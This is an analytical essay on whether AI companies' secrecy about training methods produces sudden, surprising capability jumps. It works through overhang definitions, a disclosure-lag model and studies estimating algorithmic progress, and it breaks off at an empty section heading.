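# Hidden algorithmic progress in AI and whether secrecy causes sudden capability jumps

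## The argument that secrecy about AI methods leads to sudden jumps

Hidden algorithmic progress is improvement in the methods for building artificial intelligence that its discoverers do not publish. Leading AI companies published much of what they learned through the 2010s, but they now keep most of it secret. One worry is that unpublished advances accumulate inside a few companies and then reach everyone else at once, as a sudden rise in what AI systems can do. On this view, the same progress would have arrived gradually and publicly if the companies had published as they went, and society would have had time to prepare.

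A company can keep secret how it builds its systems, what those systems can do, or how fast they are improving. The worry is that secrecy about methods will lead to surprise about capabilities, which depends largely on whether hiding the methods also hides the capabilities.

### How developers train a model

Today's leading AI systems are language models, which consist of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers build them in two stages. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in a vast body of text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Researchers track this stage using the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text that it did not train on. Perplexity is another way to express the same quantity. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts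 tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn skills and behaviours at this stage such as solving science problems, writing code and acting as a helpful and harmless assistant.

Both stages draw on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training), on data and on algorithms. What compute contributes is fairly regular. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) the loss follows the curve

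$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

where $C$ is training compute, $c$ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and $b$ is negative, so that each further doubling of compute buys less. OpenAI fitted this curve to smaller models, some with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. All of those models shared one methodology, however. Better algorithms or better data put a developer on a different curve, and an outsider who can count a company's chips but does not know its methods cannot tell which curve the company is on.

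Algorithmic progress here means any improvement in methods or data that lets a system reach the same capability with less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes two of the best-known examples. In 2017 and 2018 the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older design, the LSTM, and its advantage grew with the size of the model. In 2022 researchers corrected a mistaken rule for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. Data can matter as much as methods. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, the model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful pruning and curation of its training data.

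The research group Epoch AI estimates that all such improvements together cut the training compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. At that pace, a result needs one thirty-sixth as much compute after two years. Single developers can move faster than the average. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the startup matched the pretraining loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about one-fiftieth of the operations and for roughly half a million dollars. Magic could make that comparison only with models that anyone can download. The companies behind Claude, Gemini and the GPT models don't release the pretrained versions, so outsiders can't include them in the comparison.

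The balance between pretraining and reinforcement learning has shifted too. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback made no significant difference to them. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two later OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Tracking pretraining loss alone would have missed that gain.

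### Methods, models and products

A method is a technique for building a model, such as an architecture, a training procedure or a way of choosing data. A model is the file of parameters, or weights, that a developer produces by using compute to carry out a method. A product is a model that people outside the company can use, usually through a website or a programming interface. Developers can release or withhold each of these separately. Users of GPT-4 had access to the product but not to its methods or weights. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and technical reports on their architecture and training procedure, but not the training data.

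The internal frontier is the most capable system or method that any developer has, released or not. The public frontier is the best that outsiders can use or read about. In December 2026 Anthropic gave a rare view of the gap between them when it published a chart of its past models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), reported that the chart ended with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest release. Commercial timing is one reason for such a gap, and safety may be another. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe staff who doubt that their companies' newest models are fit for release.

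### From open papers to closed laboratories

Ten years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) described most leading developers as highly, though not maximally, open. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code, and staff and interns who changed employers took ideas with them. Publishing builds a researcher's reputation, so a company that wanted the best people had to let them publish. Google published its paper on the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that work.

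The retreat from openness followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 covers the model's exam scores and risks at length but omits its architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding these details. A month later, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, acknowledged in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023) that open models prevent a concentration of power, but said it would be irresponsible to open up the much more powerful models of the future. He also said that current capability was not yet that high, so competition seems to explain better than safety why OpenAI had already closed.

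By February 2024, the top companies were asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing, according to *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024). Google had disclosed little about how its Gemini models work. Anthropic published its safety research but withheld findings about capabilities. Meta was the exception, and it published its research and made its models downloadable.

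Google DeepMind went further in 2025. The Financial Times reported that April that the laboratory now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that authors often had to persuade several colleagues to let a paper appear (quoted in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). One DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers under the new rules. If Bostrom is right about reputation, such rules should make a laboratory lose staff, and Fortune (2026) cites talent researchers who suspect that DeepMind's did. The evidence is thin, and the largest share of those who left DeepMind in the preceding year, 25%, went to Anthropic, which has also been guarded about capabilities research for years.

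Developers also disclose less than they used to. Of the 95 notable models in the AI Index for 2025, 80 were released without their training code and 4 with open-source code; in 2020 the two groups were about equal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for their largest systems. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop is due to new criteria and the addition of four companies that all scored in the bottom half. But Meta, the exception in 2024, fell from 60 to 31 and issued no technical report for its flagship Llama 4.

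In 2026, the leading American developers sell access to their models but keep their methods secret. This secrecy can also limit what the public learns about capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Yet in November OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic responded with its own curve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's data, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) calls OpenAI's release "great and rare transparency". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the decision "took some consideration" because the figures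 show competitors where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Both companies revealed how fast they were improving but kept the methods behind the improvement private.

### The five premises

The argument from secrecy to sudden jumps runs as follows.

1. AI developers make large advances in their methods that they do not publish.
2. These advances stay secret long enough to accumulate.
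3. When developers reveal them, the accumulated advances appear to the outside world as a jump in capability.
4. Openness would have spread the same progress over smaller, visible steps.
5. Such steps leave society better prepared than a jump does.

The history of publication is relevant mainly to premise 1, and it supports only half of that premise. It shows that developers withhold their methods, but not how large the withheld advances are. A company may withhold a hundred small refinements as readily as one advance on the scale of the transformer.

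Premise 2 requires a company to keep an advance to itself long enough to add others to it, but rivals may rediscover the advance or hire people who know it. Bostrom saw ideas spread in the 2010s as staff changed employers, and staff still move between today's closed laboratories.

Premise 3 shifts from methods to capabilities. A company can keep its methods secret and still reveal each gain in capability by releasing every improved model. When OpenAI released o3, anyone could measure how far it surpassed GPT-4o without knowing how OpenAI had trained it. Secret methods produce a jump only if the developer also holds back the models that use them, does not disclose what those models can do, or puts many advances into a single release.

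Premise 4 compares the actual world with a hypothetical, more open one, and it assumes that openness would change how visible progress is but not how much of it occurs. Openness also comes in degrees. In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Krakovna (2016) noted that others often can't reproduce a result from the paper alone, because so much depends on fine tuning and hardware. A published method may therefore take a while to produce visible progress elsewhere.

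Premise 5 is a claim about institutions and the public: that they notice gradual progress, and act on it.

### What Bostrom wrote about openness

Several parts of the argument come from Bostrom's 2017 paper, though Bostrom did not combine them this way and does not assert the argument as a whole. He treats openness as several dimensions that a developer can choose separately. The two that matter most here are method openness, which means publishing algorithms, code, data or training details, and capability openness, which means publishing what systems can do and how fast they are improving, without saying how they were built.

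Bostrom comes closest to describing a jump when he discusses who would control advanced AI. If everyone had the same algorithms, he argues, control would depend on computing power, which is widely distributed and can be bought. Under closed development, however, access to algorithmic breakthroughs "might be more lumpy, stochastic, and local". A small group could stumble on a critical idea and gain an advantage that it could hardly get by trying to control the world's supply of chips. "Lumpy" here describes who has the breakthrough. This is related to premise 3 but is not the same claim, because an advance that only some groups have can still reach the public in small steps.

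In a footnote, Bostrom gives a toy model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Suppose that building an AI takes $k$ key ideas and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate $r$ per year. A lone researcher finds a given idea within $y$ years with probability $p = 1 - e^{-ry}$, and all $k$ ideas with probability $p^k$. A group of $n$ researchers who share everything with each other finds each idea with probability $q = 1 - e^{-rny}$, so its chance of finding all $k$ is $(q/p)^k$ times the lone researcher's. With $ry = 0.1$ and ten people, the group is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed if one idea is needed, and about 13,000 times as likely if five are needed. When nobody publishes, a large laboratory's advantage therefore multiplies with each idea required, which is consistent with advances accumulating in a few places.

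If everyone publishes, every group can use the same ideas and the winner is whoever adds the last one, so a group's chances grow only in rough proportion to its size. Bostrom infers that if the hardware for a far stronger system already exists and only a final algorithmic invention is missing, openness makes it more likely that a small group will supply that invention and gain control of the future. This is a difficulty for premise 4, because it means a jump can also happen when research is open.

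Bostrom supports premise 5 more directly. He writes that openness about capabilities would give outsiders a clearer view of what is coming, help societies plan and adapt, direct more investment towards keeping AI under control in the circumstances where it is most needed, and make it easier for governments to see when and where to step in. He nevertheless calls the effect of capability openness mixed, because it might worsen the race between developers. In one simple model that he cites, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, transparency about capabilities intensifies the race even when it reveals nothing that helps anyone design an AI. Krakovna, summarising Bostrom's view in 2016, classed forecasts and timelines as strategic information and reported that he thought openness about it likely beneficial in both the short and the long run, which is a less cautious position than the one in the published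 paper.

Bostrom is even more wary of publishing science and code. If every developer has the same algorithms, the race becomes closer, and a leader that needs six more months to make a system safe may be overtaken by someone less careful. Openness might also speed up AI development as a whole and leave less time to prepare, although he expects that effect to be modest. Premise 5 assumes that openness gives people more time, but publishing science and code could reduce it.

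Bostrom writes that better social planning requires openness only about projects' plans and capabilities, and that technical details may do less for general foresight. If he is right, a society could anticipate new capabilities even if methods stay secret, for instance through disclosure rules that cover test results but not training methods. Premises 1 and 2 could then both be true without anyone outside the projects being surprised.

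## Overhangs, jumps and surprises: definitions and a simple model

An overhang is a stock of unused or unseen potential that can quickly turn into capability once something releases it. Premises 2 and 3 together describe an overhang in which hidden advances build up and then come out all at once. But people who write about AI use the word for at least four different things, and secrecy can create only some of them.

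### Kinds of overhang

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a compute overhang as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software. Many more powerful systems would then soon follow the first. If the software came first, while the hardware was still expensive, powerful systems would start out rare. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates the size of such an overhang in chess, where modern algorithms are worth a hundredfold increase in compute, or about ten years, compared with older ones. Earlier computers could therefore have played much better chess with modern algorithms.

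*Taboo "compute overhang"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends avoiding the term because researchers define it in several ways. For those who must use it, the post suggests defining it as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. In a reply, a commenter prefers to define it as the possibility that one or a few easily found insights would suddenly let someone build artificial general intelligence with much less compute than the largest runs so far. The commenter's definition is the most relevant to secrecy, because a company might already have such an insight and have told nobody.

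In an algorithmic overhang, the methods exist but nobody has yet used them in a large training run. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* suggests that OpenAI had not yet scaled up its newer post-training methods, probably because competition left it too little time.

Some methods are worth more at larger scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and LSTMs and compared the compute that each design needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The largest of these models had only 29 million parameters, so any figure for today's largest models is a long extrapolation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes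 the idea to an extreme with a model that amounts to

$$C = T \cdot \min(A, T)$$

where $C$ is capability, $T$ is training compute and $A$ is the quality of the algorithms. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more compute.

An elicitation overhang exists when a model can do more than anyone has yet got it to do. Language models usually work inside a scaffold, a program that supplies tools, manages the model's notes and decides when to call it again. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with a scaffold that let it carry forward only the notes it selected. At the same reasoning setting, it scored 98.6% with OpenAI's own scaffold, which preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

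This kind of overhang may not shrink as models improve. Starace (2026) predicted that it would before comparing three scaffolds across five models in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, but the results went against the prediction. The choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the test, by 28 percentage points on the harder tasks when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures.

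OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines a capability overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how a typical person uses them. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a heavy user (at the 95th percentile) used seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the median user, and the average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), from the same month, describes the gap as the difference between what AI can do and the value people get from it.

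Secrecy can create a compute overhang. If a company keeps a better method to itself, everyone else's chips run worse ones, and if the method gets out, anyone with enough chips can start using it. An algorithmic overhang comes mostly from the expense of a large training run, although secrecy can hide the overhang from outsiders or confine a good method to a company with too few chips to exploit it. Elicitation overhangs often arise because people don't know how to get the best from a model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model's score on the public version of the puzzle games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two options that any customer could have used. A developer could also create an elicitation overhang by keeping such knowledge about its model secret. Secrecy doesn't cause the usage gap, since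 that gap concerns tools people already have.

The argument from secrecy concerns a gap slightly different from all of these, the one between the internal frontier and the public frontier. This is the gap that secrecy creates most directly. When only a developer's staff can use a finished model, the capability already exists but outsiders can't see it.

### Jumps and surprises

A capability jump is a rise much larger than the previous trend predicted. A surprise is a mismatch between what happens and what some observer expected, so the same event can surprise one person and not another. The two are easy to confuse. An AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA, for example, describes the continuity of AI progress as a measure of "surprise".

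*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) measures a jump by how many years of progress at the old rate a new development delivered at once, regardless of what anyone expected. Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly delivered more than a century of progress at the old rate. They had picked many of the trends because they suspected a jump, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

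Nuclear weapons were both a jump and a surprise. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the strength of TNT to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. The Manhattan Project worked in secret, so the bomb surprised most of the world, though not the people who built it. But the jump came from the physics, not the secrecy. A nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of material and releases far more energy than a chemical explosion, so the first working bomb would have been far above the trend even if the physicists had published every step. The maximum temperature for superconductivity also jumped, without any such secrecy. Until 1986, physicists thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, and a year later they had a material that superconducted above 90 kelvin.

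Observers can also foresee a jump. In August 1957 the first intercontinental ballistic missile cut the time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so to cross an ocean it must be moving extremely fast when its engines stop. Grace points out that anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted a leap once rockets had the range. The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 cut the time to send a short message from more than a week to hours. More people must have expected this jump, because the telegraph's backers had already tried and failed several times.

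ChatGPT surprised people without a jump in capability. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, OpenAI built it on technology that was nearly a year old and already had a far more capable model in-house. Buck, who writes for the research group Redwood Research, recalls in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that its reception seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who had worked on it. Buck was surprised too, despite having talked to similar chatbots before. The underlying capability had existed for months, but many more people were now trying it.

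Computer chess fits the remaining combination, neither a jump nor a surprise. Its progress was so smooth that Grace singles out a 2008 result for being just four years ahead of the trend. An overhang makes a jump possible but doesn't guarantee one. Chess had the hundredfold compute overhang described above, and programmers seem to have used it up gradually.

### The disclosure-lag model

Suppose that the leading developer's methods become more efficient by a factor of $g$ each year, and that outsiders learn of each level of capability $L$ years after the developer reaches it. If $E$ is the developer's efficiency after $t$ years and $P$ is the efficiency that outsiders know about, then

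$$E(t) = g^{t}, \qquad P(t) = g^{t-L}, \qquad \frac{E(t)}{P(t)} = g^{L}$$

The ratio $g^L$ is the hidden factor. An outsider using the methods behind the best system they know about would need $g^L$ times as much compute as the developer to match what the developer can do today.

| Efficiency growth per year ($g$) | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 3 | 9 |
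| 6 | 2.4 | 6 | 36 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |

These growth rates are all plausible. One Epoch AI researcher's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, so the table is only a rough guide.

Training compute rose roughly a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to *Notes and updates on GPT-5*. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, a hidden factor of 2.4 covers about a fifth of that increase and a factor of 6 about two-fifths. These fractions overstate the share of the full step between the two models, because GPT-4 also had better methods. According to Epoch AI, the best downloadable models in 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, a difference in capability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A four-month disclosure lag would hide about as much progress.

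If the lag is constant, the public curve is the internal curve moved $L$ years to the right, and both rise by a factor of $g$ every year. The hidden factor can be large but it doesn't grow, because each month the developer adds a month of new advances to its stock and reveals a month of old ones. With a steady lag of five years, outsiders would be badly out of date but would never see a jump. If they knew $g$ and $L$, they could estimate the internal frontier by extending the public trend $L$ years forward.

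The public curve changes speed when the lag does:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln P = \left(1 - \frac{dL}{dt}\right)\ln g$$

If a developer stops disclosing anything, public progress stops and secret advances pile up, in the sense that the lag grows by a year every year. If $g$ is 6, the lag has reached a year, and the developer then reveals everything within a month, public efficiency rises about sevenfold in that month, compared with the 16% rise that the earlier trend would have predicted.

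In Grace's units, closing a lag of $L$ years produces a jump of $L$ years, so a company would have to keep its progress secret for a decade to produce even what AI Impacts counts as a moderate discontinuity. This measure may understate the danger, because a year of AI progress can bring far more change than a year of progress in shipbuilding or explosives.

Releasing in large batches has a similar effect. If a developer releases a new model every $B$ years, each release multiplies the public frontier by $g^B$. With $g = 6$, that factor is about 1.2 for monthly releases, 2.4 for a release every six months and 6 for one a year. The long-run trend is the same in all three cases.

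GPT-4 and GPT-5 illustrate how much the size of the steps between releases affects people's impressions of progress. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete with a 50% success rate. By that measure, GPT-4 was a 36-fold improvement on GPT-3 and GPT-5 a 25-fold improvement on GPT-4, and Epoch AI finds both consistent with the longer-term trend. Yet GPT-4 astonished people, while many called GPT-5 a disappointment. Obsolete argues that people compared GPT-4 with much older technology but compared GPT-5 with rival models released in the previous few months. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* also attributes the feeling of slower progress to smaller, more frequent releases. Exaggerated promises and a botched launch also hurt GPT-5, so release frequency probably isn't the whole explanation.

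Now suppose that growth speeds up, with $g$ rising from 3 to 6, while the lag stays at one year. During that year, the hidden factor doubles from 3 to 6, but outsiders see no change in pace. The public curve then becomes steeper, without a jump. Such changes of pace do occur. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

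### Premise 3 in the light of the model

Premise 3 is that hidden advances appear as a jump when developers reveal them. In the model, this happens only if the lag $L$ closes suddenly or the developer releases in large batches. Secrecy about methods is not enough to cause either, because $L$ measures only the delay before outsiders learn what a system can do.

Buck notes that Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model a month after staff began using it, even though it had no plans at the time to release the model. With $g = 6$, a one-month lag hides a factor of less than 1.2. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, which corresponds to a factor of 2.8. Buck thinks competition has since made companies release models sooner, because none of them can risk holding back a leading model for that long.

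That could change if one company pulled well ahead, for example because its AI systems were speeding up its research, since it would then be under less pressure to release them. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of 20 interviewed researchers who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal and only 20% expected a public release. This is a small sample of opinion, but it describes the situation in which premise 3 would hold, with a lag that lengthens for some time and may later close abruptly.

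The effect on public capabilities also depends on whether a developer releases a finished model or publishes a method. A finished model can raise the public frontier on the day of its release, whereas other developers still have to use a published method to train a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) considers sudden, broad improvements in algorithms rare but possible, and notes that even a fundamental breakthrough might not raise capabilities much at first. Engineers may have to adapt it to existing hardware and software, and some innovations show their full effect only in large training runs. So publishing a stock of secret methods would probably produce a period of faster progress, and its timing would depend on how quickly other developers could train new models.

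Improvements also do not simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of changes whose separate effects implied a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency produced only a 7.9-fold gain when combined. Estimating a company's hidden factor by multiplying rumoured gains will therefore probably give too high a number.

### Where the model breaks down

In the model, capability rises smoothly with efficiency, but what people can do with a technology often depends on thresholds. Aircraft speed and range increased gradually after 1903. For years no aircraft could cross the Atlantic, so the gains in speed did not affect the record for the fastest crossing. That record speed roughly quadrupled in 1919, when Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight across. It would have jumped even if everyone had known the speed and range of every aircraft.

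Something similar may have happened on ARC Prize's puzzle games in 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43%. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same standard scaffold. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, rather than needing more moves as ARC Prize had expected. A moderate improvement in working out the rules could therefore produce a very large rise in the score. Some of the earlier models' low scores also came from the scaffold, so the underlying jump is hard to measure.

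The hidden factor covers only methods, but a hidden system may also have used more compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If compute grows at that rate and $g$ is 6, a six-month lag hides a combined factor of about 5, compared with 2.4 from methods alone. Epoch AI notes that if innovations change how steeply capability rises with compute, their benefit differs between small and large compute budgets, and a single value of $g$ can't describe both.

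Finally, the model assumes that secrecy has no effect on $g$. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies' internal use of their best systems determines which products appear later and how soon, because the companies use those systems to speed up research. In that case $g$ depends on the hidden frontier. If a developer kept its lag at six months, its hidden factor could still grow, because each six months would contain more progress than the last.

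## How much of AI progress is secret, and how long it stays secret

Premise 1 is that developers make large unpublished advances, and premise 2 is that these advances stay secret long enough to accumulate. Outsiders can't inspect the secret methods, but they can estimate how fast methods are improving overall, compare how much capability different developers get from the same compute, and see how long rivals take to catch up.

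### Estimates of algorithmic progress

To estimate how fast methods improve, a researcher needs to know the training compute, capability and release date of many models. The simplest approach is to pick one level of capability, list the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measure how quickly the compute needed fell. The alternative is to fit a statistical model to all the data at once.

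Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied the statistical approach to models from 2012 to 2023. According to a summary by MIT CSAIL, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year. The estimate covers only pretraining and assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Anson Ho, one of the lead researchers, calls that assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and cites a critic's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. The assumption also contradicts premise 1, that some developers know things others don't.

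The sixfold estimate dates from December 2025, when Epoch AI worked with researchers at Google DeepMind. They used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then assumed that

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $C$ is a model's capability, $F$ is its training compute and $b$ is the quality of its methods. Models in the same family share their methods, so comparing them gives $k$, the benefit of extra compute. With $k$ fixed, any further rise in capability must come from $b$. The average $k$ was 0.168, and $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6.

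Most of the uncertainty is in $k$. Only three model families, all Meta's downloadable Llama models, had enough public data. They gave annual rates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range ran from 1 (no progress) to 50. Models from closed companies may respond to extra compute quite differently from Llama.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates a much higher rate of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls, and it includes gains from post-training. Matching a level is easier than reaching it first, because followers know it is achievable and can train on the pioneer's outputs.

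The answer depends on how the capability levels are averaged. The median was 16 and a weighted average was 57, but individual levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000. One objection was that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make almost any later model look efficient by comparison. But removing both models left the median at 16 and lowered the weighted average only to 44. Missing data are a more serious problem. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but the analysis omits it because outsiders don't know how much compute it used. Including it would make the later fall in the compute needed to reach that level less steep.

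None of these estimates separates secret methods from published ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, come closer to measuring the published part alone. They trained small models with public recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut compute about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year.

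Some of the gap between twofold and sixfold may come from secret methods. But some may come from post-training, which Patel and Han did not test, or from methods that work better at larger scales than they tried. Their result also suggests that data may be among the most valuable secrets. A rival can guess an idea from a hint but has to build or buy data, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on theirs.

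### The "secret sauce" study

The most direct test of whether some developers have better methods than others comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They gathered the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They then fitted the regression

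$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

where $y_i$ is the score of model $i$ and $c_i$ is its training compute. The term $\delta_t$ depends only on the release period and captures progress that all developers share. The term $\nu_j$ depends only on the developer and represents its "secret sauce", and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains peculiar to the model.

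To convert a term into a multiplier on compute, divide it by $\beta_c$, which was estimated at 0.79, and raise 10 to the result. Microsoft's developer term was 1.407, which gives a multiplier of $10^{1.407/0.79}$, or about 60. This means a small developer would need about 60 times as much compute to match Microsoft. Nvidia's multiplier was almost the same, and DeepSeek's was the lowest of the ten major developers, at 2.3. Shared progress between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. That is roughly consistent with the older estimate of threefold a year.

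Efficiency also varied within companies. A model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th, after controlling for developer and release period. Companies evidently don't apply their best methods equally well to every model they train.

At the frontier, however, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. By their figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, and that increase alone could account for the whole improvement in the score. They conclude that better methods mainly let developers build smaller and cheaper models, and contribute only modestly to the most capable ones. If they are right, premise 1 is weak for the systems that matter most to the argument from secrecy.

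The conclusion depends on compute figures that are partly guesses. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, about $4 \times 10^{27}$ operations. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than $10^{26}$ operations, which is one-fortieth of that estimate. If the estimate is too high, the regression attributes gains to compute that came from better methods.

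Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates and still found that compute was the main cause of progress at the frontier. The top model in that version is DeepSeek V3, which they estimate took $10^{25.8}$ operations to train. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, at about $4 \times 10^{24}$, a sixteenth as much. The estimates probably differ because Mertens and colleagues multiply a model's total parameters by the amount of its training text, while V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each word fragment. On Epoch AI's figure, V3 used about five times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, rather than 80 times. Compute would then explain much less of the improvement, and DeepSeek would look far more efficient than the study suggests.

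The results are also least informative about the companies with the most secrets. OpenAI's developer term corresponds to a multiplier of about 10, but its standard error is nearly as large as the term. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no advantage to more than a hundredfold advantage.

The 61-fold difference isn't good evidence of secrets either. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text written by larger models. Nvidia made its Minitron 4B model by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining what was left. The study's compute figure for Minitron matches the retraining alone and leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Both companies published papers explaining their approach. A developer's term in the regression measures how efficient the developer is, for whatever reason, and can't show whether the reason is secret.

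Finally, the main analysis excludes ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When they are included, compute explains less of the progress at the frontier, though it remains the largest factor. The data also end before the release of GPT-5, which surpassed GPT-4.5 with less training compute. The study is fair evidence that compute drove most progress up to early 2025, but weaker evidence that the leading companies' hidden methods are unimportant.

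### Methods that pay off only at large scale

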